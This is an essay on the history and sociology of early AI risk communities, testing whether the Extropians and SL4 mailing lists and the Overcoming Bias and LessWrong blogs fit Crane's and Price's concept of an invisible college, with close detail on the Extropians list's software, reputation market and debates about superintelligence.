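# Mailing Lists and Blogs as Invisible Colleges of Early AI Risk Thought

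## The people, the four online venues and the question

Between about 1990 and the early 2010s, much of the thinking about dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) took place on the mailing lists Extropians and SL4, the group blog Overcoming Bias and the community website LessWrong. The people who wrote there were programmers, students, economists, philosophers and hobbyists, and hardly any of them were paid to think about the subject. They worked out a shared vocabulary, recruited new members and started organisations.

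Sociologists use the term "invisible college" for an informal communication network that links productive members of a research area who work in different places. The American sociologist Diana Crane developed the idea in a 1972 book with professional scientists in mind. It is less obvious whether the term also describes mostly unpaid people writing to one another online.

### What AI risk meant to these writers

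AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. It includes deliberate misuse by people, but the writers in the four venues mostly worried that a machine more capable than people would pursue goals that harm them.

The worry has two parts, capability and goals. Arguments about capability usually started from the "intelligence explosion", an idea the British statistician I. J. Good published under that name in 1965. As Eliezer Yudkowsky restated it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, and the process could continue until the result vastly exceeded human intelligence.

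Such a machine would still need a goal, and people would have to specify it. Science fiction writers had explored this difficulty long before the mailing lists existed. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots follow an instruction to serve and obey people and guard them from harm so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. They act without malice, but their instruction leaves out most of what people care about.

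There is much to fear only if a machine is very capable and also has a bad goal. People can switch off a weak machine whose goal is bad, and many of these writers were hoping for something like a very capable machine with a good goal. They called its arrival the singularity. The Singularity Institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), defined the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" and counted brain-computer interfaces and genetic engineering among the possible routes, alongside AI.

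The early messages do not express the alarm that came later. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a new mailing list, a forerunner of SL4, for people who wanted to bring the singularity about "as fast as possible". He barred discussion of whether a given future was desirable in principle, and sent anyone who wanted to argue about that, or about ethics in general, back to the Extropians list. By 2001 he had published a long treatise on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI designed to have reliably beneficial goals.

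Warnings about extinction did not always alarm readers either. In March 2000 an SL4 subscriber forwarded a newspaper article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared that new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Joy mainly feared that malicious individuals would release things that copy themselves, a different danger from a machine with harmful goals of its own, though he also thought robots might become more intelligent than people. Greg A (2000), the chief executive of Fact Technologies, replied on the list that the answer was more automation, using the kind of technology his firm was developing.

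Those who took the danger seriously disagreed about what form it would take. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts, which they later collected in a book, over whether a machine could improve itself very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected something more gradual.

### Transhumanism and four of its adherents

Most of the early participants came to AI through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. The Extropians, the best organised transhumanists of the 1990s, also strongly disliked government. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, a notice to the list, included machine intelligence among the many topics their magazine covered, along with life extension, mood-altering drugs, artificial wombs, electronic money and how to abolish income tax.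 A reporter for The Observer (1995) met programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians at a gathering in a Californian apartment, and called them "a science faction, if you like".

Four people recur in everything that follows.

Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to the United States, held two posts outside universities, as president of the Extropy Institute and editor of its magazine, *Extropy*.

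Robin Hanson, an American economist, worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA before earning a doctorate. He joined George Mason University in 1999 and received tenure in 2005.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, joined the Extropians list in 1995, well before he finished his doctorate. In 2005 he became the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University.

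Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American born in 1979, had no university education and no academic post. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), where he worked as a research fellow.

When the Extropians list began in 1991, Bostrom was about eighteen and Yudkowsky about twelve. Eight years later, Yudkowsky still had no organisation behind him. In *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the other subscribers how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, which was concerned with nanotechnology, had found their first funders and volunteers and how they had incorporated, but told them not to take the question as a promise.

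Hanson's situation was different again. In an account of his own career, he credited tenure with letting him keep up a wide range of research and start blogging in November 2006, about the time he also became a research associate at FHI. George Mason was not paying him to study AI risk, but tenure gave him the security to write about whatever he liked. These people were not all simply outsiders, and the differences between their jobs matter when comparing them with Crane's scientists.

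### The four venues

| Venue | Type | Years of activity | Founder or host | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians | Mailing list | 1991 to the early 2000s, then a successor list | Extropy Institute, under Max More | Transhumanism and future technology in general |
| SL4 | Mailing list | From early 2000 or before; almost silent by 2011 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | The singularity and advanced AI |
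| Overcoming Bias | Group blog | November 2006 to early 2009; afterwards mainly Hanson's own blog | Robin Hanson, with FHI as sponsor | Errors in human judgement and how to correct them |
| LessWrong | Community blog | From February 2009; busiest in 2011–13 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, with FHI as sponsor | Human rationality |

LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* says SL4 was created "around 2001", but the article about Joy was sent to the SL4 address on 12 March 2000, so the list was running by then. LessWrong opened in stages. Its administrators were testing it in February 2009 and let other users post from 5 March, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. It has never closed, although *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) records a steady decline in 2015 and 2016 before a new team took over in 2017.

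"Host" is a loose word too. When Overcoming Bias opened, a blogger reported in *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) that it was part of FHI. A profile of Hanson on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety, also calls it the institute's blog and names him as lead editor. But Overcoming Bias' *About* page says that none of the supporting organisations paid the bloggers or necessarily endorsed their opinions. The owner of another mailing list told his subscribers in *everything-list and the Singularity* that FHI sponsored LessWrong and that Yudkowsky "effectively" owned it.

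### How the tools worked

A mailing list is an email address that forwards each message it receives, including replies, to every subscriber. To join Extropians in 1997, a person sent a one-line email to a program, which added the sender's address to the list. Hundreds of subscribers could read an argument between two people, and a stranger could join in without an introduction.

Email made free entry possible, but the people in charge still had to choose it. The early Extropians list admitted only paying members. By the time of More's notice, membership of the institute cost $30 a year in the United States and a back issue of *Extropy* usually cost $7, but he mentioned no fee in his instructions for joining the list.

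On a group blog, several authors publish on one website and readers comment underneath. The format leaves open who is talking to whom. Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery* quotes Hanson's distinction between a forum, whose contributors are "primarily talking to each other" and do not mind if others listen, and a blog, whose contributors share the work of writing for an audience. He preferred the word "forum" for Overcoming Bias. A forum in his sense is much closer to an invisible college than a magazine is. LessWrong went further by letting registered users publish their own posts as well as comments.

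Anyone can study these exchanges now because their archives are public. Software copied each message to a web page, with its author, date and subject line, and the pages stayed up after the conversation ended. Boyd Kane, who built a searchable copy of the Extropians archive, reports in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) that the archive holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or 256,000 over twenty years with the successor list included.

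The list began before those eight years. In a thread called "Nextropians", Yudkowsky (1999) admitted that he had somehow got the idea that it started in 1996. Harvey Newstrom, another subscriber, had just told him that the list was older, but that members could not copy messages to outsiders and nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky was appalled. Although he was a regular participant, he had dated the list's beginning from the surviving record, and a historian could easily make the same mistake. The evidence for the years before 1996 is mostly recollection and print.

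### Three questions

Does Crane's concept fit these networks? What did cheap online tools contribute to them? Could the same community have formed without those tools? A good answer to one of these questions can easily be mistaken for an answer to the others.

An invisible college has a core of a few highly productive members, through whom most of the others are connected, and its members work on the same connected problems. To test whether the venues fit this description, a researcher needs to know who replied to whom, how unevenly the writing was spread and whether the participants took up each other's problems. Archives are well suited to this work. Kane's round figures come to about 45 messages a day and 65 per author, but these averages don't show how the writing was distributed, and a few dozen people may have written most of it. Any introduction is bound to begin with More, Hanson,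 Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who are famous because of what they did later, but a search that starts from them will tend to find them at the centre. It would be safer to start from all 2,000 authors and work out which of them were central.

Even if the concept fits, that would reveal nothing about the internet, because the scientists Crane described kept in touch through letters, telephone calls, draft papers and conferences.

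To find out what the online tools added, one has to trace particular events, such as an academic using a term coined in a post, or a reader with no connections writing in and later joining the staff of an institute. Participants' opinions help a little. Yudkowsky (2000), objecting to a new approval procedure for people joining the Extropians list, wrote that the list's main use was as a "de facto major rendezvous point for futurists", and that barriers to entry would kill it. This is a clear claim about why openness mattered, though he made it during a quarrel. The list's survival does not refute him, since More had presented the procedure as a stop-gap.

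Subscribers also read *Extropy*, and some met in person at the institute's conferences. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the keynote speech at the one in Santa Monica in June 1995. If two members shared an idea, one could have got it from the other through *Extropy* or at a conference rather than on the list.

The hardest question is whether the community could have formed without the tools. No archive can answer it, however complete, because an archive contains only people who had email. The evidence has to come from comparing the community with enthusiasts who organised by post and print, and from what its own members were doing earlier. Part of the community existed before the Extropians list. *Extropy* first appeared in 1988, three years before the list. After moving to California in 1984, Hanson got to know the people around Xanadu, an early project to build a worldwide system of linked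 documents. They discussed AI and nanotechnology face to face, and many of them joined the list when it opened.

But Hanson was an adult who lived nearby. Yudkowsky joined the same conversation as a teenager by writing to the list, and it is harder to see how he would have got into that circle by post. The two cases suggest different answers, and neither settles the question.

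## What Price and Crane meant by an invisible college

The phrase "invisible college" is about three centuries older than its use in sociology. The chemist Robert Boyle used it in letters of 1646 and 1647 for a set of friends who hoped to learn about nature by experiment and who belonged to no formal institution. Scholars now generally doubt that these friends were the group that had met in London from 1645, an identification Thomas Birch made in the eighteenth century. Popular histories often present Boyle's friends as the Royal Society of London before it had a name, but the evidence is thin, consisting of three dated letters. Some scholars think Boyle was writing about the circle around Samuel Hartlib, who gathered news from many correspondents and passed it on.

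Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, took up the phrase in lectures he gave in 1962 and published the next year as *Little Science, Big Science*. Unlike Boyle's friends, the scientists he described had the support of universities and laboratories. Their college was invisible because it spanned these institutions but did not officially exist in any of them.

### Price's hundred colleagues

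Price (1965) started from the growth of science, estimating in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* that the numbers of papers and scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time. Even at the slower rate, three centuries allow twenty doublings, roughly a millionfold increase. Nobody can read a literature that grows this fast, so scientists specialise, and within a specialty they rely on people they know.

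Price put the upper limit of such a group at about 100 members. *Beyond Invisible Colleges* (Chubin, 1985), a review of the research that Price and Crane inspired, quotes his reasoning. When a country had only 100 or so scientists, they could all belong to one society. Later they could split into specialist societies of that size, but by the 1960s even the smallest branches of a subject had outgrown that size. The limit comes from how many colleagues one person can deal with personally. By 1965 Price was writing of about 100 authors "give or take a factor of two", or 50 to 200.

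Harvey's (2012) entry *Invisible college*, in a glossary of social research, reproduces Price's description of how members kept in touch. They sent one another reprints of published papers, preprints of unpublished ones, and even "pre-preprints" of work in progress. They also became good at getting invited to centres where other members worked, staying briefly at each before moving on to the next and eventually going home. After a few years of visits and summer schools, "everybody who is anybody has worked with everybody else". Members gave one another prestige as well as information. Price took it for granted that institutions supported them, but thought they were more loyal to the group than to those institutions.

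Price's evidence came mostly from citations. He found that papers cite the whole of the older literature more or less at random, but also heavily cite work from the last few years. These recent papers fall into clumps, with many citations inside each clump and far fewer between clumps. A typical clump seemed to be the work of about 100 authors. Price also found that around half of the papers in a field came from roughly the square root of the number of authors, so ten people out of 100, and that most authors who had published only once or twice never published again.

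None of this shows that the authors knew one another. Two people can cite the same papers for years and never exchange a letter.

### Crane's questionnaire

Diana Crane's work addressed that gap. In *How Scientists Communicate*, a short look back at the project, Crane (1989) recalls that Price invited her and a few others who were starting similar work to a small conference in his office. They first asked whether scientists talked to one another about their research and formed groups in some meaningful sense, or simply read each other's papers.

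Crane distinguished the invisible college from the research area around it. A research area is a set of people working on the same connected problems, whether or not they know one another. In her 1972 book, quoted by Harvey, Crane defined an invisible college as "a communication network of a subgroup of researchers within a research ...", so a person could publish in the area without having any contact with the college.

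Crane studied 102 authors in mathematics who worked on finite groups, and 221 in rural sociology who worked on how farmers take up new techniques. She explained the spread of ideas among the rural sociologists in much the same way that they explained the spread of new techniques among farmers.

For *Social Structure in a Group of Scientists* (1969), Crane mailed the rural sociologists a questionnaire about their relationships with other scientists, including informal communication, co-authorship and thesis supervision. She arranged the answers in a grid, with the respondents along one side and the people they named along the other. She then multiplied the grid by itself to find indirect ties, a method she took from the sociologist James Coleman. If Ann names Bob and Bob names Carol, the first multiplication links Ann to Carol, and further multiplications find longer chains.

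A blog summary of the paper, *Diana Crane* (2011), gives the sizes of the five groups into which she sorted her authors.

| Group | Papers in the area | Still working in it | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| High producers | More than 10 | Yes | 8 |
| Medium producers | 4 to 10 | Yes | 11 |
| Aspirants | Fewer than 4 | Yes | 33 |
| Defectors | 4 to 10 | No | 9 |
| Transients | Fewer than 4 | No | 86 |

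The table adds up to 147 people, well short of the 221 authors in the book, perhaps because some of them never returned the form. More than half of the 147 were transients. Even so, ties to one or more of the highly productive scientists brought the others into a single large network of influence and communication. The eight high producers were at the center of it. They had close ties with each other, many of the less productive authors named them, and they had supervised or written with many of the rest.

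Another of Crane's results fits her hypothesis less well. She had specified two signs of social organisation in advance: authors in the area would have more ties with one another than with outsiders, and some would take part much more than others. Participation clearly differed, but the authors named outsiders about as often as insiders (51 per cent to 49), so on a strict reading her hypothesis met only one of its two criteria.

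Crane defended her view by arguing that the outsiders were scattered. Only one of them collected more than ten mentions, so they could not give the area a common direction as its own leading members could. This seems fair, since a couple of hundred people attracted about half of all the mentions and the rest of the academic world shared the remainder. Crane later presented the result as a strength, arguing that ideas from other fields are essential to innovation.

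### Her stages of growth

Crane thought that a research area grows because its members influence others to join. This kind of growth follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens.

Suppose an area can attract at most 100 people, and 10 have already published in it. In each period, every author tries to recruit one person chosen at random from the 100. Since 90 of them have not yet published, nine in ten attempts succeed, and the ten authors bring in nine newcomers. In general, *N* authors in an area with a maximum of *K* people bring in *N*(1 − *N*/*K*) newcomers per period. Rounded to whole people, the calculation runs as follows.

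| Period | Authors at the start | Attempts that succeed | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 2 | 19 | 81% | 15 |
| 3 | 34 | 66% | 22 |
| 4 | 56 | 44% | 25 |
| 5 | 81 | 19% | 15 |
| 6 | 96 | 4% | 4 |

At first the total nearly doubles in each period, because every newcomer becomes a recruiter. By the end it grows slowly, because the many recruiters have hardly anyone left to recruit.

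Crane's book divides the life of a research area into four stages along this curve. A promising discovery first attracts a few people, who are only loosely organised. During the rapid growth that follows, productive scientists recruit students and collaborators, and the invisible college takes shape. Growth then slows as members solve the main problems or get stuck on them, and they split into narrower specialties and argue more. Finally the problems run out and people drift away. The curve flattens in this last stage but cannot fall, because it is a running total of everyone who has ever published.

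Some of her evidence does cover a long period. *La diffusion des innovations scientifiques* (Crane-Hervé and Lécuyer, 1969; Crane-Hervé is Crane) reports her analysis of everything published over 25 years in one problem area in sociology. About a third of the innovations appeared when only 5 per cent of the eventual authors had published. The innovations that others used most seem to have spread by personal influence, and only when highly visible scientists were associated with them. In the last decade of the period, the area produced fewer new ideas and its members accepted fewer. This fits a life cycle, but the evidence comes from one area. Crane admitted in 1989 that the empirical studies behind the model had looked at scientists at a single point in time, so she had to infer how their networks changed.

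### Schools, theory groups and movements

A school, in Crane's sense, is a closed group that follows a leader's system and resists outside criticism. She compared schools to religious sects, which break away from a church, emphasise doctrines they think it has neglected and quickly expel members who deviate. An invisible college has leaders too, but they carry ideas between research areas, and their followers can disagree with them. But Crane thought an invisible college also needed some closure for knowledge to accumulate. The difference is therefore one of degree, and some groups are hard to classify.

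The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied how behaviour is shaped by its consequences. Drawing on research by D. L. Krantz, Crane thought his followers had some of the characteristics of a school, because they seemed closed to outside influence. She pointed out that a group with its own journal can avoid referees from other areas. Skinner's followers otherwise look like a good candidate for an invisible college, since they had a shared set of problems, leading figures and students.

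But Krantz described the isolation between Skinner's followers and other psychologists as mutual. If other psychologists were also ignoring the Skinnerians, the lack of contact doesn't show that the Skinnerians refused to listen to criticism, since they may have received very little. To call a group a school, one needs to see how it responds when an outsider objects.

Nicholas Mullins, who had been at Price's conference, would have asked how far the Skinnerians had developed. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, sets out the stages through which Mullins thought a theory group passes on its way to becoming an established specialty:

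- In the normal stage, a few people have come round to a similar view of a problem, and they may not even be in touch.
- In the network stage, pairs and threes discuss their work regularly and begin to recruit. This is the closest to an invisible college, although Mullins's networks are smaller than Crane's.
- In the cluster stage, the group has a name and a culture of its own, with students and usually three or more PhDs concentrated in one or a few institutions.
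- In the specialty stage, institutions regularly train people for the subject and give them posts in it.

By this measure the Skinnerians were no longer an invisible college. Mullins also thought that a network comes to resemble a school towards the end of the network stage, when its members agree on a programme and publish it. Crane saw schools as a wrong turn that slows science down, but on Mullins's account successful groups may behave rather like schools as they develop. Publishing a manifesto could therefore be a good or bad sign for a group, depending on what happened next.

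*Intellectual movement* is a still broader term. *A General Theory of Scientific/Intellectual Movements* (2005), by Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, aims to explain disciplines, subfields, theory groups and even bandwagons with a single theory. They define a movement as a collective effort to win acceptance for a programme of thought or research that other scholars resist. The Skinnerians qualify because they wanted to change how psychologists in general worked. They would qualify even if they had never written to each other privately, whereas an invisible college requires informal ties. One group can be a college, a school and a movement at once, because the first term describes who its members talk to, the second how they treat criticism, and the third what they are trying to achieve.

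### What the critics said

Reviewers soon found fault with Crane's curves. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom, whose review Chubin quotes, thought that straight lines or exponential curves fitted most of her graphs just as well as the logistic. In the worked example, the totals 10, 19 and 34 alone suggest exponential growth, while 34, 56 and 81 look roughly linear. The ceiling shows up only at the end, so it can't be seen while an area is still growing. Nigel Gilbert and Steve Woolgar added that specialties have no natural boundary, so the shape of the curve depends on which publications the researcher counts.

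Crane conceded much of this in 1989, when she called her model "highly speculative" and her data very limited, though she thought later studies had mostly supported her. Her finding about the core came from the questionnaire, so it never depended on the curve. Zaltman (1974), in *A note on an international invisible college for information exchange*, used similar methods on high energy physicists and found a small elite in several countries who were in frequent contact and whom their profession rated as doing the most important work in the field. So there is decent evidence that such cores exist, but rather weak evidence that the areas around them grow along any particular curve.

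Hagstrom also suggested that an area with weak organisation may be very new or very old, or may have no home in an established discipline. We therefore cannot tell from weak organisation alone whether a network is failing as a college or merely lacks an institutional base.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, had a more basic objection. Crane wrote on the opening page of her book that scientific *knowledge* grows along a logistic curve, but she and Price had counted publications and authors, and a field can produce many papers while adding very little knowledge.

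Collins also doubted that questionnaires and citations could ever trace how knowledge travels, because much of it is tacit. In his example, a pupil learning algebra can say who taught her to solve equations and roughly when, but nobody can name the week they learned to use symbols. Scientists similarly pick up a sense of what they may do with a concept or a piece of apparatus, and they can't say where they got it. People also forget the sources of ideas they can put into words. Collins cites a theoretical physicist who said that many people forget within six months who suggested an idea to them. The contacts they forget may be the most important ones. Following the sociologist Mark Granovetter, Collins argued that close colleagues tend to know the same people and the same things, so new ideas are more likely to come from slight acquaintances.

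For his own research he chose laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He could interview people in each laboratory about their recent contacts, and he could clearly tell whether a laboratory had acquired the know-how by whether its laser worked.

Crane had anticipated part of this. She described citations and questionnaires as approximate measures, used several kinds of tie together hoping they would make up for one another's faults, and included the relationship between student and supervisor, through which a lot of tacit knowledge presumably passes. Collins credited her for that but complained that she never showed the separate network each kind of tie produced. He seems to be right about what she measured. Her claim that a few people connected the rest holds up fairly well against his argument. But her larger claim, that their connections explain how knowledge grows,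 needs evidence about what they told one another, and by her own later account she had paid much less attention to that.

Harvey also points out a danger of circularity. If invisible colleges are necessary for rapid growth, then any science that grows rapidly must contain one, and the sociologist only has to find it. Terms like "research area" are loose enough that a determined investigator usually will. Harvey adds that the theory counts an idea as accepted knowledge once it has circulated in the college, and so doesn't explain how other scientists come to accept it. The best protection against circularity is to decide beforehand what a group would have to lack *not* to count as an invisible college.

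By 1990 Leah Lievrouw was asking whether an invisible college is a structure, meaning a pattern of ties that an investigator draws from records, or a social process, meaning the communication itself. The distinction matters because a citation map can link scientists who never communicated and miss others who corresponded often. Zuccala (2006), in *Modeling the invisible college*, replied that a college needs both, and proposed a new definition and a research model with three components: the subject specialty, the scientists as social actors, and the "information use environment", roughly the setting in which they find, exchange and use information. This is more a plan for research than a refutation of Lievrouw, but it is sensible because it requires investigators to study how people communicated as well as who was connected to whom.

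### From post to email

Well before most academics had email, Cronin (1982), in *Invisible Colleges and Information Transfer*, discussed how developments in communications technology were likely to affect invisible colleges, particularly in the social sciences. Scientists later began using blogs, wikis and social networking sites for the kind of informal exchange Crane had asked about.

With email, it costs no more to send a draft to 2,000 people than to 20, and nobody needs an invitation to a summer school to join the discussion. But Price derived his figure of 100 from the number of colleagues a person can deal with, and email does not raise that number. A mailing list with thousands of subscribers might therefore contain one invisible college of the usual size, several, or none.

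### Seven tests

Crane never set thresholds for what counts as an invisible college, so the tests below turn her findings, and the lessons of the criticisms, into criteria that a group can fail. They apply to people on a mailing list as readily as to rural sociologists. A group that fails only the sixth test counts as a school, and a group that has only the informal ties counts as a circle of friends.

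1. **Shared problem.** Members work on connected questions and take up one another's answers. A common enthusiasm is not enough.
2. **Informal ties.** Members exchange drafts, advice and criticism outside formal publication. Citations alone cannot establish this.
3. **Productive core.** A few people do a large share of the work, and most of the others are connected through them. The investigator has to find these people by counting.
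4. **Recruitment by the core.** Newcomers enter through the productive members, as their students, co-authors or correspondents, and some of them go on to do work of their own.
5. **Cumulative publication.** Later work cites, corrects and extends earlier work. A pile of separate contributions fails, however large it is.
6. **Openness to outsiders.** Members use ideas from other fields, answer critics and keep dissenters among them. Isolation counts against a group only so far as the group itself is responsible for it.
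7. **Growth.** The number of contributors rises as existing members draw in new ones, and the result does not depend on a convenient choice of whom to count. Given Hagstrom's objection, the rise need not follow a logistic curve.

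## The Extropians list as a general forum for futurists

When the Extropians list was open only to members of the Extropy Institute and other paying subscribers, most contributors already knew one another, according to *List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998), a notice to subscribers. Around mid-1995, the institute moved the list to majordomo, an off-the-shelf program, and dropped the fee. Many people then joined who had never met any of the others. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the newcomers.

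The scientists Price described mostly wrote to people they had met on their travels, and the early list worked much the same way. After 1995, members often wrote to each other first and met later, if they met at all. Spike Jones (2001), a regular, described the list as a forum for ideas about the future and "an ongoing party of sorts", and said many real-life acquaintances had started there.

The rules were fairly light. Members could pass messages to outsiders if the author agreed, according to the heading of Extropy Institute's *Extropians Digest V93 #0394* (1993). The administrator, Harry Shapiro, could suspend a topic, and in July 1993 he called a temporary halt to an argument about whether rituals can improve the mind. The later rules in *Remember The Faqs* (1997) discouraged personal abuse, called for labelled subject lines (PHIL, SCI and so on) and ruled out "debating the basics".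 Anyone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect the others to refute the argument and then ignore it.

This last rule counts against the list's openness to outsiders. But the rule's examples concern politics and death, and subscribers argued freely about whether a superintelligent machine would treat people well.

### Threads and filters

From about August 1993 the list ran on a program by Ray Cromwell, an engineering student. The program dated each message and added a header that directed replies to the whole list. It grouped messages into threads by comparing their subject lines and a field in each reply that identified the earlier message. The dates followed the list's own calendar, which counted years from 1620, when Francis Bacon published his *Novum Organum*. July 1993 fell in the year 373 P.N.O.

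Each subscriber also had an "agent", a part of the program that selected which messages to pass on. Cromwell (1994) explained in *mailing list software* that a subscriber could exclude an author or a thread by emailing a command. Every night the agent sent the subscriber a list of the messages it had held back, in case they wanted any of them.

Cromwell saw in the program's logs that most people who filtered at all told the agent to exclude everything, looked over the list of withheld messages every twelve hours, and asked for the threads that sounded interesting. He was replying to a user who had found it quicker to delete unwanted messages by hand, and he agreed that emailing commands to a program was too painful to do often.

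When two people argued about AI on the list, some of the other subscribers may have received only the subject line. The audience for any one argument was therefore smaller than the number of subscribers, and most subscribers might hardly have noticed a small invisible college among them.

After the list moved to majordomo, people kept proposing new filters. *More on message filtering*, a 1999 message, suggested that subscribers could borrow one another's settings, so that a newcomer could read what a trusted regular chose to read.

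### The Hawthorne Exchange

Some subscribers hoped a market could show who was worth reading. In 1993 Brian Holt Hawthorne, a software engineer, was running the Hawthorne Exchange, or HEx, where subscribers traded shares in reputations for a play currency called thornes. They could buy shares in one another, the novelist Vernor Vinge, a cryonics company, the topic of AI or the list itself. The idea was that people would buy shares in those they admired, so a high price would indicate a good reputation.

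The exchange published a price table every night and calculated the value of each reputation by multiplying its last price by the number of shares outstanding. According to the table for 26 July in *Extropians Digest* (1993), the subscriber Perry Metzger had issued a million shares in himself, but only 66 were outstanding, at a last price of 25 thornes. With so few shares in circulation, two friends could set a price with a single trade. Shares in the exchange itself made up three quarters of the market's total value, while shares in AI made up about 0.05 per cent.

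Two brothers named Goebel pushed up the prices of their own reputations, told Hawthorne what they were doing and suggested how he might prevent it. Nick Szabo, who later became known for his work on digital money, complained that several reputations were selling for over a thousand times what they were worth. He also announced a newsletter of market tips at 100 thornes an issue.

The programmer Hal Finney raised a deeper objection in the *Extropians Digest* of 27 July. Share prices would follow reputations only as long as everyone believed they would. Once prices began to drift, traders would follow the prices instead, and the connection would break. Finney argued that dollars are different because banks must accept them from people paying off their mortgages, whatever the banks think of dollars at the time, whereas nobody had to accept thornes for anything.

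Tim May, a subscriber who wrote about cryptography, later confirmed how easy the cheating was. In *Experiments on Mailing Lists*, May (1997) recalled using his thornes to drive up his own share price, then paying an uninterested member $15 in real money for more. By January 1994, when he left the list, he had the largest portfolio. He wrote this account to talk another mailing list out of similar schemes, so he had a reason to make the exchange look silly. But his story fits the table of 26 July, which ranked his shares third by total value.

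May also described an experiment with private justice, in which subscribers could take their quarrels to competing "protection" services. He founded one with himself as the only member, so he answered to nobody. He thought these schemes took up a lot of the list's attention and made the flame wars worse.

The exchange's prices mostly reflect who was good at raising prices, so they are a poor measure of who mattered on the list.

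### How busy the list was

The list's traffic varied widely. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded one of the list's weekly reports and joked to May about how quiet it had become since he left. Subscribers had posted only 24 messages. The heading gives the period as 23 May to 3 June, but the daily averages are correct only for a seven-day period. *Extropians By Subject*, an index for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages.

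| Period | Messages a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 1994 | About 50 | Cromwell's average |
| A week in late May or early June 1994 | 3 | The list's own statistics |
| January 1997 | About 40 | What May had heard |
| August 2000 | About 53 | The monthly index |

May blamed the slump on a new subscription fee. He had left by then and was relying on what friends told him, but the timing fits, and traffic did recover after the fee was dropped. The 24 messages came from 21 people, none of whom wrote more than twice. By that count the list had no core, although Max More alone contributed 18 per cent of the text, and one quiet week is too little evidence to establish who was central.

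The archive of 130,000 messages that Boyd Kane made searchable is a better basis for counting. But about a year and a half is missing between the end of the archive and the start of the successor list, which subscribers set up after technical trouble with the old one. Some digests from 1993, before the archive begins, survive elsewhere in copies sent to More's own email address.

### AI among the other subjects

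In July 1993 Robin Hanson asked the other subscribers what big problems their favourite technologies might cause. He thought people who took these technologies seriously were better placed to see the dangers, and that it was prudent to look at the downside first. He offered twenty possibilities to start with, including runaway nanotechnology, world government, wars with aliens, people torturing copies of themselves, and "insolent AI".

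Several respondents worried about jobs or the power of the state. Peter McCluskey said he was most concerned about AI, which might harm the human race through hostility or "merely the indifference we show to ants".

McCluskey developed his argument for this in reply to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had proposed giving robots an internal system of rewards, so that a robot would feel good whenever it judged that its owner was happy. McCluskey thought this might work if programmers designed an intelligent machine piece by piece. But he expected the first AIs to come either from copying human minds, which would refuse to be slaves, or from artificial neural networks and simulated evolution. He argued that such networks would become intelligent because the whole system rewarded independent thought, which fits badly with obedience. He also could not see how anyone would verify that the conditioning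 had worked.

Moravec, an established researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also sent the list a draft chapter on the age of robots. It described an Earth kept peaceful by laws built into the robots, while machines in space compete and eat one another. Hanson asked why people would not enforce such laws in space if they could enforce them on Earth, and why competition would spare Earth if it would defeat the laws in space. He also found Moravec's economics sloppy and mentioned that he wanted to study economics himself. Members of an invisible college circulate drafts for criticism in this way, and on the list Hanson could correct Moravec's economics without having any standing in that field.

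Exchanges like these were a small part of the traffic. In the digest of 16 July 1993, which includes Hanson's question, 7 of the 23 messages were about new rules for the Hawthorne Exchange, and another forwarded a long paper on vegetarian diets. One was an order to sell shares, apparently sent to the whole list by mistake.

The list was still a general forum seven years later, in August 2000. Fewer than 20 of that month's roughly 350 subject lines are plainly about AI, robots or the singularity, and none of them mentions a danger from AI. Many more are about life extension, genetically modified crops, copyright, guns, new planets and the safety of soya. Several are about Yudkowsky.

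Subject lines are a crude guide to the content of threads, since discussions wander and a title like "Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again" could refer to almost anything. Also, people who mainly wanted to discuss AI could by then do so on SL4. Even so, AI risk was clearly a minority interest on Extropians.

### Would a superintelligence be good?

In September 1998 list members had a long discussion with Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity. Much of it was about how soon the singularity might come and whether people could understand what came after. Finney (1998) compared humans to ants, but pointed out that even ants can predict some of what people do.

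That December, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued about whether such a being would be good. Bostrom was 25 and at the London School of Economics, and Yudkowsky was 19. Yudkowsky thought that if something really is the moral thing to do, a superintelligence will work that out and act on it. If it doesn't, he admitted, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except by trying.

Bostrom replied that a very intelligent being could recognise what is good without having any motive to do it, as some very intelligent but wicked people show. He wanted to build strong moral drives into the machine, linked to a moral system that highly valued human survival.

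Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers got the values wrong, or if two of the values conflicted. A machine ordered to preserve humans would need a definition of "human". If the definition were too rigid, the machine might keep people alive for ever while forbidding them to change, or even to relieve their boredom. He thought the programmers' errors would either cancel out or grow, and that nobody could predict where a growing error would lead. He considered it safer to build a machine that sought correct answers and let it find them.

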